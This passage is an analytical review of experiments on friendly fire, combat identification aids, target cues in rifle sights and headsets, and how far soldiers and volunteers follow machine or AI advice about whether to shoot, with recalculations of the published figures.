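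In the first experiment, students carrying infrared guns walked through nine zones on one floor of a building. In each zone, a research assistant pointed a gun at them. The students had to shoot anyone with a hat and spare anyone without one. They made four circuits, or 36 encounters, at each of three proportions of foes. In the second experiment, other students stood in a hallway while a masked person stepped into a doorway 5.8 metres away for about 1.5 seconds. Foes wore their caps backwards and friends wore them forwards. Each student did 180 trials with mostly foes and 180 with mostly friends. They also did both versions of the digit test, responding by pulling the gun's trigger.

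| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot | Foes not shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building search, 7 students | 11% | 3.6% | 0% |
| | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| | 89% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Doorway, 13 students | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| Digits on a screen, same 13 students | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% |

The 23.5% figure is uncertain because each of the seven students met only four friends in that condition. The doorway result is more reliable because each student met about 20 friends among the 180 people. An earlier paper, *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013), reports on the same 13 students, so it is not independent confirmation.

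The students shot hardly any friends when friends were common, so they could see which way the cap faced. Wilson and colleagues infer that many of the wrong shots were failures of response inhibition. After a run of foes, pulling the trigger becomes the default, and the student recognises the friend too late to stop. The students fired at foes after an average of 1,111 milliseconds when most people were foes and 1,248 when few were, and those who fired faster tended to shoot more friends (a correlation of −0.64). The times include the moment the actor took to step into view.

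Expectation may also explain part of this. When eight people out of nine are foes, it makes sense to expect a foe and to require less evidence before firing. The students' average results imply a signal-detection criterion, c, of about 0 with few foes and about −1.0 with many, which is a large rise in readiness to fire. They also imply that sensitivity, d′, fell from about 4.5 to 3.0, although the caps were just as easy to see. Both measures are rough because the students missed so few foes. If expectation alone were at work, d′ should have stayed the same. The drop fits the idea that students sometimes knew the answer and fired anyway. It also means that a low d′ in a shooting test doesn't prove poor eyesight or poor identification.

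A device that tells friend from foe does little good, even when its label is correct, if the label arrives after the shooter's finger has started to move or if the shooter already knew which the target was.

None of the students had an aiming aid. But in the doorway task, Wilson and colleagues told them that their exact aim was not very important, because a pull of the trigger counted as a hit. In a sense, they all had a perfect aiming aid that took no time to use. Their errors show what can happen when aiming no longer delays the shot, but they don't show that easier aiming caused the errors, because no group had to aim carefully for comparison. The link between speed and errors has a similar weakness, because it compares faster people with slower people, who may differ in other ways. Making one person faster might not have the same effect.

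The results suggest that an aiming aid is more likely to cause harm in a firefight than on a patrol through a town. The students' errors rose sharply somewhere between 50% and 89% foes. Most people on a town patrol are civilians, so soldiers do not get into the habit of shooting. A firefight in which soldiers shoot one enemy after another is much closer to the 89% condition, and a sight that lets them fire faster could strengthen the habit. The students had little experience with guns and faced no danger, so the percentages themselves do not carry over to soldiers. Trained soldiers might even make more of these errors. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people made more of them after practice, and suggest that practice could make soldiers quicker to fire and so less able to stop.

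### The target hand-off trial

The closest thing to a controlled trial of a device in a soldier's sight tested a target cue. In *Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System* (Levesque, Banko and Binsch, 2015), eight Canadian infantrymen fought as a section in 64 computer-simulated missions, some with the hand-off system and some without, against other soldiers playing the enemy. When one soldier marked a location, the others saw a red arrow in their sights showing which way to turn, and then a flashing red diamond over the spot.

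The researchers expected the section to fight better with the system, but they found no statistically significant effect. In the attacks against enemies who could shoot accurately, the section took 15 casualties over eight missions without the system and 17 over eight with it. The time from an enemy's first shot until the section put him out of action did not differ significantly either.

With only eight soldiers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, so Levesque and colleagues estimated how large an effect their data allowed. If there was an effect, they estimated an 87% chance that it was beneficial. The most likely effect was a 20% cut in the time an enemy survived, and the plausible range ran from a 53% cut to an increase of 12% or 15% (the paper gives both figures). They also suspected that the simulation exaggerated the benefit, because its markers were always perfectly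 placed and players of such games have a poorer sense of their surroundings than soldiers in the field.

About 300 simulated civilians walked around in each patrol mission, so the researchers could have counted how many the section shot with and without the system, but they report no such count. They also started timing only when an enemy fired, which had already identified him as an enemy. The trial therefore gives limited evidence about how fast a section deals with known enemies, but none about whether soldiers took less care over people who might have been harmless.

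Under high threat, the soldiers rated the missions as slightly more mentally demanding with the system than without it. That is weak evidence against the idea that helpful sights free up attention for judging people, although reading arrows is different from having a computer aim. A useful display in a rifle sight also gives soldiers a reason to aim at people before deciding anything about them. The soldiers suggested moving the display to a headset so that they would not have to point weapons at people in populated areas to get information.

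### The dispute over Rapid Target Acquisition

In 2020, when the Army had just begun to issue Rapid Target Acquisition, critics warned that it could lead to careless shooting and to fratricide, the killing of soldiers by their own side. A former special operations soldier, who asked not to be named, gave the most specific warning in Cox's article. He said that beyond 100 yards a thermal device can show people as warm blobs, with no way to tell friend from enemy. He imagined a soldier swinging the rifle around until something hot crosses the view, then steadying it just enough to fire one shot.

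This worry is separate from the one about time, because a soldier could take the full 0.4 extra seconds to look and still learn nothing if the picture lacks the details that matter. The Army's newer goggles combine the thermal image with ordinary night vision, which the former soldier thought removed some of the risk. But the wearer chooses how strong the thermal layer is, and a high setting makes people easier to find while hiding details that help identify them, such as the pattern of a uniform or the curve of a rifle's magazine.

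Dakota Wood, a retired Marine officer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was more worried that soldiers who only have to put a dot on a target would lose the shooting habits they need when the system fails. He also saw the appeal of letting more soldiers shoot well without exceptional marksmanship.

Brigadier General Anthony Potts, who led the Army office responsible for soldiers' equipment, answered with a demonstration. National Guard troops, tired from a hard field exercise, hit an average of 17 targets out of 40 with their existing sights. After a couple of hours of training with the new equipment, they went through another demanding exercise, at night and in snow, and hit 34. He said the Army would keep teaching marksmanship with backup iron sights.

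The doubling of hits is good evidence that the system helps soldiers hit targets, even though the troops used the new equipment second, after extra practice, and Cox reports only Potts's averages. But it doesn't address the warning about fratricide, because Potts described no targets that the soldiers were supposed to leave alone. The Army did not respond to Cox's question about fratricide.

A related device did worse in later tests. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a Microsoft headset that used the same kind of wireless link to the rifle sight, and the Army planned to replace the goggles with it. DOT&E found that soldiers gave an early prototype low scores for shooting in 2019, partly because of problems with Rapid Target Acquisition. In June 2022 an infantry company compared version 1.0 with its existing equipment in missions and on firing ranges, by day and by night.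 On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. They disliked it for several reasons, including its poor display in low light and their inability to tell friend from foe.

That test shows that a device meant to speed up shooting can slow it down, and slower shooting does not guarantee better judgement if the soldier can't see properly. It is weak evidence about Rapid Target Acquisition in the goggles, because the headset had many faults of its own. No published count of wrongful shots supports the complaint about telling friend from foe. In April 2025 the Army stopped testing and producing IVAS and announced a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command, which DOT&E plans to cover in future reports.

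Potts's demonstration could test the critics' claim with two small changes. Some of the 40 targets could represent friendly soldiers or unarmed people, and half of the troops could use the new equipment first. The Army could then compare how many friendly or unarmed targets the troops shot with each sight, and how long they looked before firing.

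## Do shooters notice when a device marks the wrong target?

Identification aids and target cues sometimes mark the wrong person. Experiments suggest that users catch some of these mistakes, mainly when they have a good view of the target or a picture to check it against.

### What a missing reply means

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*. Troops had used special lights and heat-reflecting tape to recognise each other, but these also helped the enemy find them. The US Army then worked on friend-or-foe devices that use coded signals. In the infantry version, a soldier points a rifle-mounted laser at someone and sends a coded query. The soldier gets the message "friend" if that person's helmet carries a working transponder, a radio that answers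 such queries, and "unknown" if no valid answer comes back.

A person marked "unknown" may be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army doesn't use the transponders, or a fellow soldier with a flat battery or a broken antenna. An earlier estimate put the hardware's reliability at nearly 99%, but Kogler expected it to be much lower in combat, partly because some friendly soldiers would have no transponder.

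How much a missing reply shows depends on who else is around. Suppose that a soldier is equally likely to aim at any of E enemies, C civilians and F friends, and that a share r of the friends have transponders that answer. The chance that someone who doesn't answer is an enemy is

E ÷ (E + C + (1 − r) × F)

If there are 10 enemies, 5 friends and no civilians, and 60% of the friends have working transponders, 12 people will not reply to the device. Ten of them are enemies, so the chance that someone who doesn't reply is an enemy is 83%. Repairing every transponder raises it to 100%. In a town with 5 enemies, 5 friends and 40 civilians, the chance is only about 11%, with or without the repairs. Even a perfect friend-or-foe device therefore gives a shooter almost no information about whether a person in a crowded street is a threat.

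Kogler notes that these devices cannot positively identify a threat, so they are not designed to recommend shooting. A soldier who takes "unknown" to mean "enemy" is relying on the device for an identification it cannot make.

### A live-fire test

Kogler tested whether soldiers notice when a device marks the wrong target, using 12 US military police who fired live ammunition on an outdoor range. Silhouettes popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each run had ten threats in a "tiger stripe" camouflage pattern and five friends in the Army's standard pattern. Kogler told the soldiers to shoot every threat on sight and to keep shots at friends and noncombatants to a minimum. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest goggles made the light close to that at dusk.

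In some runs the soldiers identified targets by sight alone. In others they could press a switch on the rifle and hear either "friend" or "unknown" in a headset. One version of this simulated aid identified all five friends, while the other identified three and gave "unknown" for the remaining two. Both gave "unknown" for every threat. Kogler told the soldiers before each run how reliable the aid would be.

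The table gives the number of friends the soldiers fired at, out of 60 in each condition.

| Light through the goggles | No aid | Aid that identified 60% of friends | Aid that identified all friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 (33%) | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| 10% | 22 (37%) | 12 (20%) | 0 |
| 2% | 41 (68%) | 17 (28%) | 0 |

With the perfect aid, nobody fired at a friend in 180 opportunities. The unreliable aid also reduced wrong shots, but the reduction was statistically significant only with the darkest goggles.

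The raw counts suggest a milder reading of the wrong shots with the unreliable aid in the dark, which Kogler treats as a case of over-reliance. In each run the aid failed to identify two friends, and no soldier fired at more than two. Very probably, then, all the wrong shots were at the unidentified friends. If so, soldiers wearing the clearest goggles fired at 38% of the unidentified friends, compared with 33% of all friends when they had no aid. The figures were 50% and 37% with the middle goggles, and 71% and 68% with the darkest. On this reading, the aid protected the friends it identified and left the others in only slightly more danger than they would have been in without it.

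Some increase was reasonable. Two thirds of all the silhouettes were threats, but 83% of those the aid marked "unknown" were threats, so a soldier who understood the aid should have needed slightly less evidence to fire. On average, the results show little sign of automation bias.

The average may hide the aid's effect on some soldiers, because they differed widely. Over three unaided runs, one soldier fired at 14 of 15 friends and another at only one. In the darkest goggles, the second soldier fired at no friends without the aid but at two with the unreliable aid. That is one run by one person, so it may be chance. But treating "unknown" as permission to shoot would add the most shots at friends among soldiers who otherwise hold fire when unsure.

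The soldiers relied more on the aid when they could see less. After each run, Kogler asked how much of the decision had come from vision and how much from the aid. On average, the soldiers attributed a little over half of it to vision in the clearest goggles and less than a fifth in the darkest. They therefore relied on the aid most when they were least able to notice its failures. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a soldier who can't make out the camouflage has nothing better to go on. But it makes an unreliable aid most dangerous at dusk, when the soldiers also needed help most.

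The aid did not slow the soldiers down, which surprised Kogler. They took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at a threat with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it, even though querying the target took 1.9 of the 3.3 seconds. Apparently they decided much faster once they had an answer. Each silhouette soon dropped out of sight, so very slow decisions would have appeared as missed threats instead of raising the average time, but the soldiers missed about one threat in ten with or without the aid.

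Still, 1.9 seconds is a long time in a close encounter. Blair and colleagues found that a suspect can raise a gun and fire in less than 0.4 seconds. A device that a soldier has to point and query suits a guard watching a distant treeline better than a soldier who meets someone in a doorway.

Kogler's soldiers stopped shooting friends altogether when they had a perfect aid, so most of their errors probably came from not knowing who the target was. In the doorway experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, people shot friends they could easily recognise because they could not stop themselves in time. Having to press a switch and wait for an answer may also have helped Kogler's soldiers by delaying the shot.

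Kogler's test had no civilian targets, so it could not measure the most worrying outcome of an "unknown" reading, which is that a soldier shoots a civilian. The soldiers also faced silhouettes that could not shoot back, and firing at every target marked "unknown" would have been a fairly good strategy.

### Telling users how reliable an aid is

If overtrust causes automation bias, telling users an aid's true reliability should reduce it. Kogler's experiment couldn't test this because every soldier had that information. But the results suggest that the information had a limited effect on how the soldiers thought they were deciding. When the aid was 60% reliable, they attributed only about ten percentage points more of their decision to vision than when it was perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant.

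The 60% figure also described the aid poorly, because it was only the share of friends that the aid identified. If "unknown" counts as the correct output for a threat, the aid was correct for 13 of 15 targets, or 87%. "Friend" was right every time, and "unknown" meant a threat 10 times out of 12. A soldier who heard only "60% reliable" might have wrongly doubted the message "friend". Kogler's soldiers don't seem to have made that mistake, but a separate figure for each message would have given them less to work out.

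In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), as Kogler describes it, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had college students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of military terrain. An aid that was 60%, 75% or 100% reliable helped them decide whether a soldier was there. The students were not especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was. They over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it, even when its reliability was very low. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested automation bias, excessive trust and lack of motivation as possible causes.

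This seems to conflict with Bartlett and McCarley's finding that volunteers made too little use of an aid that was right 93% of the time. Both results make sense if people adjust too little for an aid's reliability, and so rely too much on a poor aid and too little on an excellent one. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why a general warning against trusting machines could lead people to use the best aids even less.

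People do respond to some information about an aid. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people imperfect advice on a target-detection task from an aid labelled "expert" or "novice", with a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. People were more willing to follow the expert aid when its stated confidence was high. Such labels improve judgement only if they are accurate, because people may also respond to a false claim of expertise.

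Justin Hollands at Defence Research and Development Canada and Greg Jamieson at the University of Toronto studied a more complicated kind of disclosure, using automatic target detection, software that looks for people in a scene and draws boxes around them. According to the technology news site Motherboard, a soldier stood in a room surrounded by screens and looked through the sight of a modified rifle, which showed yellow boxes around some of the figures. The researchers simulated the software, which let them control how often it was right. They told the soldier how reliable it was, usually between 50% and 100%, and whether it detected some kinds of people more readily than others. In some tests it was better at detecting friends than enemies.

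Hollands reported that soldiers detected targets much better with the boxes than without, whichever way the software was biased. When the researchers told them which way it was biased, the soldiers' judgements about who was friend or foe shifted in that direction.

The second result could be good reasoning, even though it sounds like automation bias. Suppose the software draws a box around 90% of friends and 50% of enemies, and that friends and enemies are equally common. A figure with a box is then a friend 64% of the time, while a figure without one is an enemy 83% of the time. A soldier who knows this should lean towards "friend" when there is a box and lean more strongly towards "enemy" when there isn't. A soldier who doesn't know it may take the box to mean "shoot here".

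Hollands's statement doesn't show whether the soldiers identified people more accurately. Motherboard concluded that the software helped soldiers shoot better, but better detection and a change in identification could accompany either more or fewer wrong shots. This tendency is also hard to use safely outside a laboratory. A figure without a box could be either an enemy or a friend whom the software failed to detect, so a missing box is as ambiguous as a missing reply.

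Knowing that an identifying sign is unreliable can also make people more reluctant to fire. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had people play an infantry soldier in a computer simulation. Players could tell friends from enemies by uniform, equipment, behaviour and whether a friend-or-foe system identified the figure as friendly. In some blocks of trials, one of the visual or behavioural signs varied, so that not every friend or not every enemy fitted the usual description. Players required much more evidence before firing when friends varied and slightly less when enemies varied, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

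The players' adjustments changed how many enemies they shot but had no detectable effect on how many friends they shot, so extra caution in this experiment meant more missed enemies. Soldiers who learn that some friends don't answer the query might respond the same way. Kogler's soldiers did not. They missed about as many threats with the unreliable aid as without it, but they were under orders to shoot threats on sight.

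### Cues that are easy to follow

A target cue changes where the user looks, so it can help with the marked target but make the user overlook everything else. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, reviews two earlier studies that found this problem. In the first, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had soldiers look for hostile targets with a cue that was 85% reliable. The cue appeared either on a hand-held display or as an arrow that a headset laid over the scene. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, and did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. In both this study and the second, by Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), headset cues also made people less likely to detect high-priority threats that had no cue.

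Psychologists use the term attentional tunnelling for when a user's attention stays on the marked object and its surroundings at the expense of the rest of the scene. This leads to omission errors, in which the user misses something the device did not mark. Checking the marked object more carefully would not prevent these errors.

Warden and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the cue points to the wrong thing. They built 48 objects out of coloured toy blocks and spread them around a room at three heights. In each trial, a student wearing an augmented-reality headset studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it. The headset provided one of three cues, or none:

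- an arrow that kept pointing to the object as the student's head turned
- a small map of the room with the object highlighted
- the picture of the object, which stayed on the display

The analysis covered 56 students. The cues were always right for half of them, but for the other half each cue was wrong in two of 12 trials (17%). In those trials, a lookalike that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape, replaced the pictured object in the room. The arrow and the map led to the lookalike, and the correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present". Warden and colleagues had warned this second group that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

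| Cue | Correct responses when the cue was right | Correct responses when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

Without a cue, students were correct about 65% of the time. They did almost as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow. For the picture, the paper also gives 57% correct, but 43% fits better with its statement that students made errors in about 60% of these trials.

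The arrow was the best cue when it was right, but students with the arrow were far less likely than those with the picture to catch a mistake. They took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, which suggests that some of them had doubts, even though they usually chose the lookalike.

Warden and colleagues attribute most of the arrow errors to automation bias. That may overstate the bias, because students with the arrow had weaker evidence against the cue. Students with the picture could compare it directly with the object, but students with the arrow had to rely on their memory of a picture they had seen several seconds earlier. Some of them may have checked as carefully as they could and still accepted the lookalike. A better comparison would be with students who had no cue and faced a room where a lookalike had replaced the target. Some of those students would presumably have chosen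 the lookalike too, so their error rate would probably have been higher than the usual 35%.

The practical lesson is much the same under either explanation. A cue that quickly directs a soldier to a person doesn't help her check whether he is the right one. If she has seen the target only in a photograph, keeping that photograph on the display would give her a chance to catch the software's mistake, provided she had time to look.

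Warden and colleagues also provide a simple model of when a cue saves time. Someone who searches without help looks at one object after another and finds the target, on average, halfway through. The search time is therefore

a + n × T ÷ 2

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect each one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A perfect pointer reduces this to a + T. With 48 objects, it saves the student about 24 inspections, and the arrow saved about 10 seconds, or roughly 0.4 seconds for each. Leaving the picture on the display saved no time at all. Students with that cue took longer than students with none, probably because they compared more carefully.

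A cue saves less time when there are fewer places to search. An arrow might help a soldier scanning 48 windows a lot, but it helps a police officer facing one man very little because the officer has nowhere else to search. A false cue could still mislead the officer.

### Boxes in a lethal-force task

The toy-block experiment tested students and involved no shooting. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided Target Recognition Visual Design Impacts on Cognition in Simulated Augmented Reality*, used a task closer to a soldier's. Forty male US soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them while about ten civilians moved around. The soldiers had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly or hostile, then let him pass or shoot him. Some patterns were purely friendly or enemy designs, and others blended the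 two in a 65/35 or 51/49 mixture. The 51/49 patterns were almost impossible to identify as friendly or hostile.

Each soldier did the task with figures marked by yellow boxes, with figures marked by a soft yellow glow, and with no marks. When marks were used, the approaching figure always had one, but each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of getting one. Three or four civilians in view typically had false marks, so only about a fifth to a quarter of the marks were correct. Gardony and colleagues had told the soldiers that the system could mark civilians and that they should ignore those marks.

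Neither kind of mark significantly changed the soldiers' overall error rate. They misjudged 7% of the pure patterns, 12% of the 65/35 mixtures and 50% of the 51/49 mixtures. They misjudged friends about twice as often as enemies (31% against 15%), so when unsure they tended to see a threat, with or without the aid. The marks also didn't help them spot the approaching figure any sooner.

Soldiers with boxes took slightly longer to decide and were no more accurate. On average, they let the figure come to 25 metres before deciding, compared with 27.7 metres when there were no marks. At the speed the figures moved, that is a difference of less than a second, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

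The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four nearby windows. If the marks had caused attentional tunnelling, soldiers should have missed more of these civilians. They detected 87.5% overall, and the marks had no general effect. The soft glow may have been an exception. With it, soldiers detected 81% of civilians who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% of those who appeared at a set time. The soldiers also found the glow more frustrating than having no marks, and several said it was uncomfortable to look at.

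This result is reassuring, but the marks were unlikely to help or harm much in this task. The approaching figure could appear in only four places, so soldiers barely needed help to find him. The same was true of the civilian in the window, who also moved to attract attention and appeared in about 80% of trials. A real threat may appear only once and in an unexpected place. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the frequent false marks may have made the soldiers distrust the system.

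The experiment did not test whether a false mark leads soldiers to shoot someone. Soldiers pulled one of two triggers, "friend" or "enemy", and their answer always applied to the figure in camouflage. A false box could distract them from that figure but could not lead them to shoot a civilian. The marks also did not indicate whether the figure was friendly, so the soldiers had no wrong identification to follow or reject.

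This helps explain why the soldiers ignored the marks while most students followed the arrow. The students had to search many objects, their cue was usually right, and they could check it only against memory. The soldiers could already see the person they had to judge, and most of the boxes in view were obviously wrong.

### When an imperfect aid is still worth having

Jamieson told Motherboard that target-detection software "doesn't have to be perfect" to help soldiers. The experiments support him up to a point. An aid with reliability r improves accuracy overall if

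r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong) > accuracy without the aid

For the arrow in the experiment by Warden and colleagues, the left side comes to about 76%, compared with 65% without a cue. The arrow was worth having even though students caught few of its mistakes. If the other figures stayed the same, it would stop being worth having once its reliability fell to about 68%. The left side for the picture comes to about 74%, and the picture would do better than the arrow if reliability fell below about 77%. These thresholds are rough, because people may check a cue more carefully once they find it is often wrong. The calculation also gives equal weight to choosing the lookalike, which is like shooting the wrong person, and to wrongly concluding that the target is absent, which is like missing an enemy.

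The kind of mistake an aid makes can matter more than its reliability. The unreliable friend-or-foe aid in Kogler's test gave only one definite message, "friend", which is a reason to hold fire. When it failed, soldiers mostly relied on their own judgement, so the aid prevented many wrong shots and seems to have caused few. The arrow only marked where the target was supposed to be, and when it was wrong, it led students to make mistakes they might not have made without it. An aid that labelled people "enemy" would have the same problem.

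A friend-or-foe device could also mark an enemy as a friend, for instance if the enemy had captured a transponder. Kogler did not test this, but his soldiers never fired at a silhouette that the perfect aid had identified as a friend, so they probably would not have fired at such an enemy either.

Better detection can lead a soldier to shoot more unarmed people, because she might misjudge anyone she notices. Suppose a village has 100 unarmed people, and a soldier notices 50 of them and mistakenly shoots one in 50 of those she notices. On average, she shoots one unarmed person. If target cues help her notice 90 people and her judgement of each stays the same, the average rises to 1.8. She will also notice more enemies, which may save her life and may justify the added risk to unarmed people. But a test that measures only how many targets soldiers find would show only the improvement, and one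 that measures only the error rate per person noticed would show no change.

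## Do people follow AI advice about whether to shoot?

In a simulated drone mission, volunteers identified enemies and then changed most of the answers that a robot disagreed with, although its advice was random. Australian officer trainees deciding whether to shoot people in video clips showed no detectable response to labels on the screen, whether the labels were right or wrong. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, sometimes followed wrong advice, but less than half as often as civilians. Differences in what people could check, who took part and how the researchers counted errors probably explain much of the variation in results.

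The studies also differed in the advice they gave. The robot gave its opinion on whether a building held enemies or civilians, then commented on the person's choice before the person decided whether to fire. The West Point cadets received an opinion on whether an aircraft was friendly. The Australian labels only named objects, so the trainees still had to judge whether the person in the video was a threat.

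### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 undergraduates a difficult memory test presented as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, a student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick over a picture meant enemies, and a tilde (~) meant civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

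The robot told the students beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They did not know that it would contradict half of their first answers, whether or not they were right, and they did not find out during the test how well they were doing. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

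A second experiment repeated the test online with 423 American adults.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students' accuracy across all of Experiment 1 fell by about nine percentage points, not 18, because the robot disagreed in only half of the trials.

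The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. In Experiment 1, students deferred about equally to a life-size robot in the room and to a projection of it. In Experiment 2, people reversed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid contradicted them and 65% when a machine did so through a text box. This makes the results more relevant to soldiers, whose aids are more likely to display text than to talk and gesture.

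### How blindly did people follow?

The reversal rate doesn't show whether people used any judgement of their own. Whenever the robot disagreed with a wrong answer, the robot was right, so anyone with some sense of their own mistakes should have reversed more wrong answers than right ones. Holbrook and colleagues don't give the two rates separately, but anyone can work them out by assuming that first answers were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as they were overall. With a for the accuracy of first answers, R for the share of answers reversed and F for the accuracy of final answers, the rates are

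share of right answers reversed = (R + a − F) ÷ 2a

share of wrong answers reversed = (R − a + F) ÷ 2(1 − a)

By this calculation, the students in Experiment 1 reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If they had reversed 58% of their answers at random, 46% would have ended up correct instead of 54%. So they were not following the AI blindly, but they still gave up more than half of their right answers.

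Applied to Experiment 2, the same arithmetic implies that people reversed 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones, which is implausible. In Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, people were more likely to reverse wrong answers in both experiments. Either first answers were unusually accurate in the trials with disagreement, or one of the published percentages was calculated differently. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect, and the 53% and 72% are only estimates.

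Reversing an answer can be perfectly sensible. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and the robot, independently, with probability r. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

The robot will be right in more than half of disagreements whenever r is greater than p. If a student is right 72% of the time and a robot 90% of the time, the robot will be right in 78% of their disagreements. The robot in the experiment was right in only about 28% of its disagreements with students. If the students believed it was more accurate than they were, they were mistaken, but reversing their decisions was logical given that belief.

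Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have taken the robot's frequent disagreement as a sign that it was faulty. But 12 trials gave them little evidence to judge by. Even a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with such a student in about four of the 12 trials on average, with about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing in six or more.

People's opinions of the robot fit the overtrust explanation. In Experiment 2, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and the more highly they rated the robot relative to themselves, the more answers they reversed. However, they gave these ratings after the test, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having deferred to it. In Experiment 1, students also tended to reverse the answers they were less sure of. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for answers they reversed and 66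 for answers they kept despite the robot's disagreement.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people ignore what they can see. The students trusted the robot too much, but the symbol had disappeared before the robot spoke. They could check its advice only against an uncertain memory, not against a gauge, weapon or uniform they could look at again.

In both experiments, people were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so false advice could more easily persuade them to spare an enemy than to attack civilians. This is mildly reassuring, although soldiers who might die if they spare an enemy have a reason for reluctance that the volunteers didn't have.

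### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they then received an opinion attributed to an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

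Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest scores switch after 20% of the AI's opinions, those with moderate scores after 25%, and those with the highest scores after 16%. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little expect too much of it, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

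Most of the gap between these rates and the much higher ones in the robot experiments comes from how the studies count trials. Horowitz and Kahn include every trial with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the respondent. Advice that is randomly right half the time conflicts with people's answers about half the time. If almost nobody changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, respondents changed their answers in about 40%, 50% and 32% of disagreements. The highest of these rates is not far below the 58% in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment.

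The curve does not show how much people should rely on the AI, because those who switch less may be rejecting more wrong advice or more right advice. The AI was right only half the time, so anyone who could do the task better than chance would have done best never to switch, though respondents could not have known this.

A separate analysis gives better evidence that knowing about AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn checked whether people who had scored below 60% during practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The share of switches to the right answer rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. But few respondents were near the top of the scale, and people who know a lot about AI may also be better at this kind of task for other reasons.

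Many respondents could hardly do the task. The average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Respondents who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18% of the AI's opinions, while those who got none right switched after more than 25%. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer, even with a good view of the wings and tail.

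### What the West Point percentages count

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

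Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. A second analysis included only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for differences in practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about twice as high mainly because it excluded the trials in which the advice was right.

The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times and the civilians 143 times. Kahn and colleagues divided these counts by 516 and 1,592 trials, about as many as one would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. The second analysis covers only the rounds with wrong advice, roughly half as many. In some of those rounds, the person still had no reason to switch because the wrong advice agreed with their wrong first answer.

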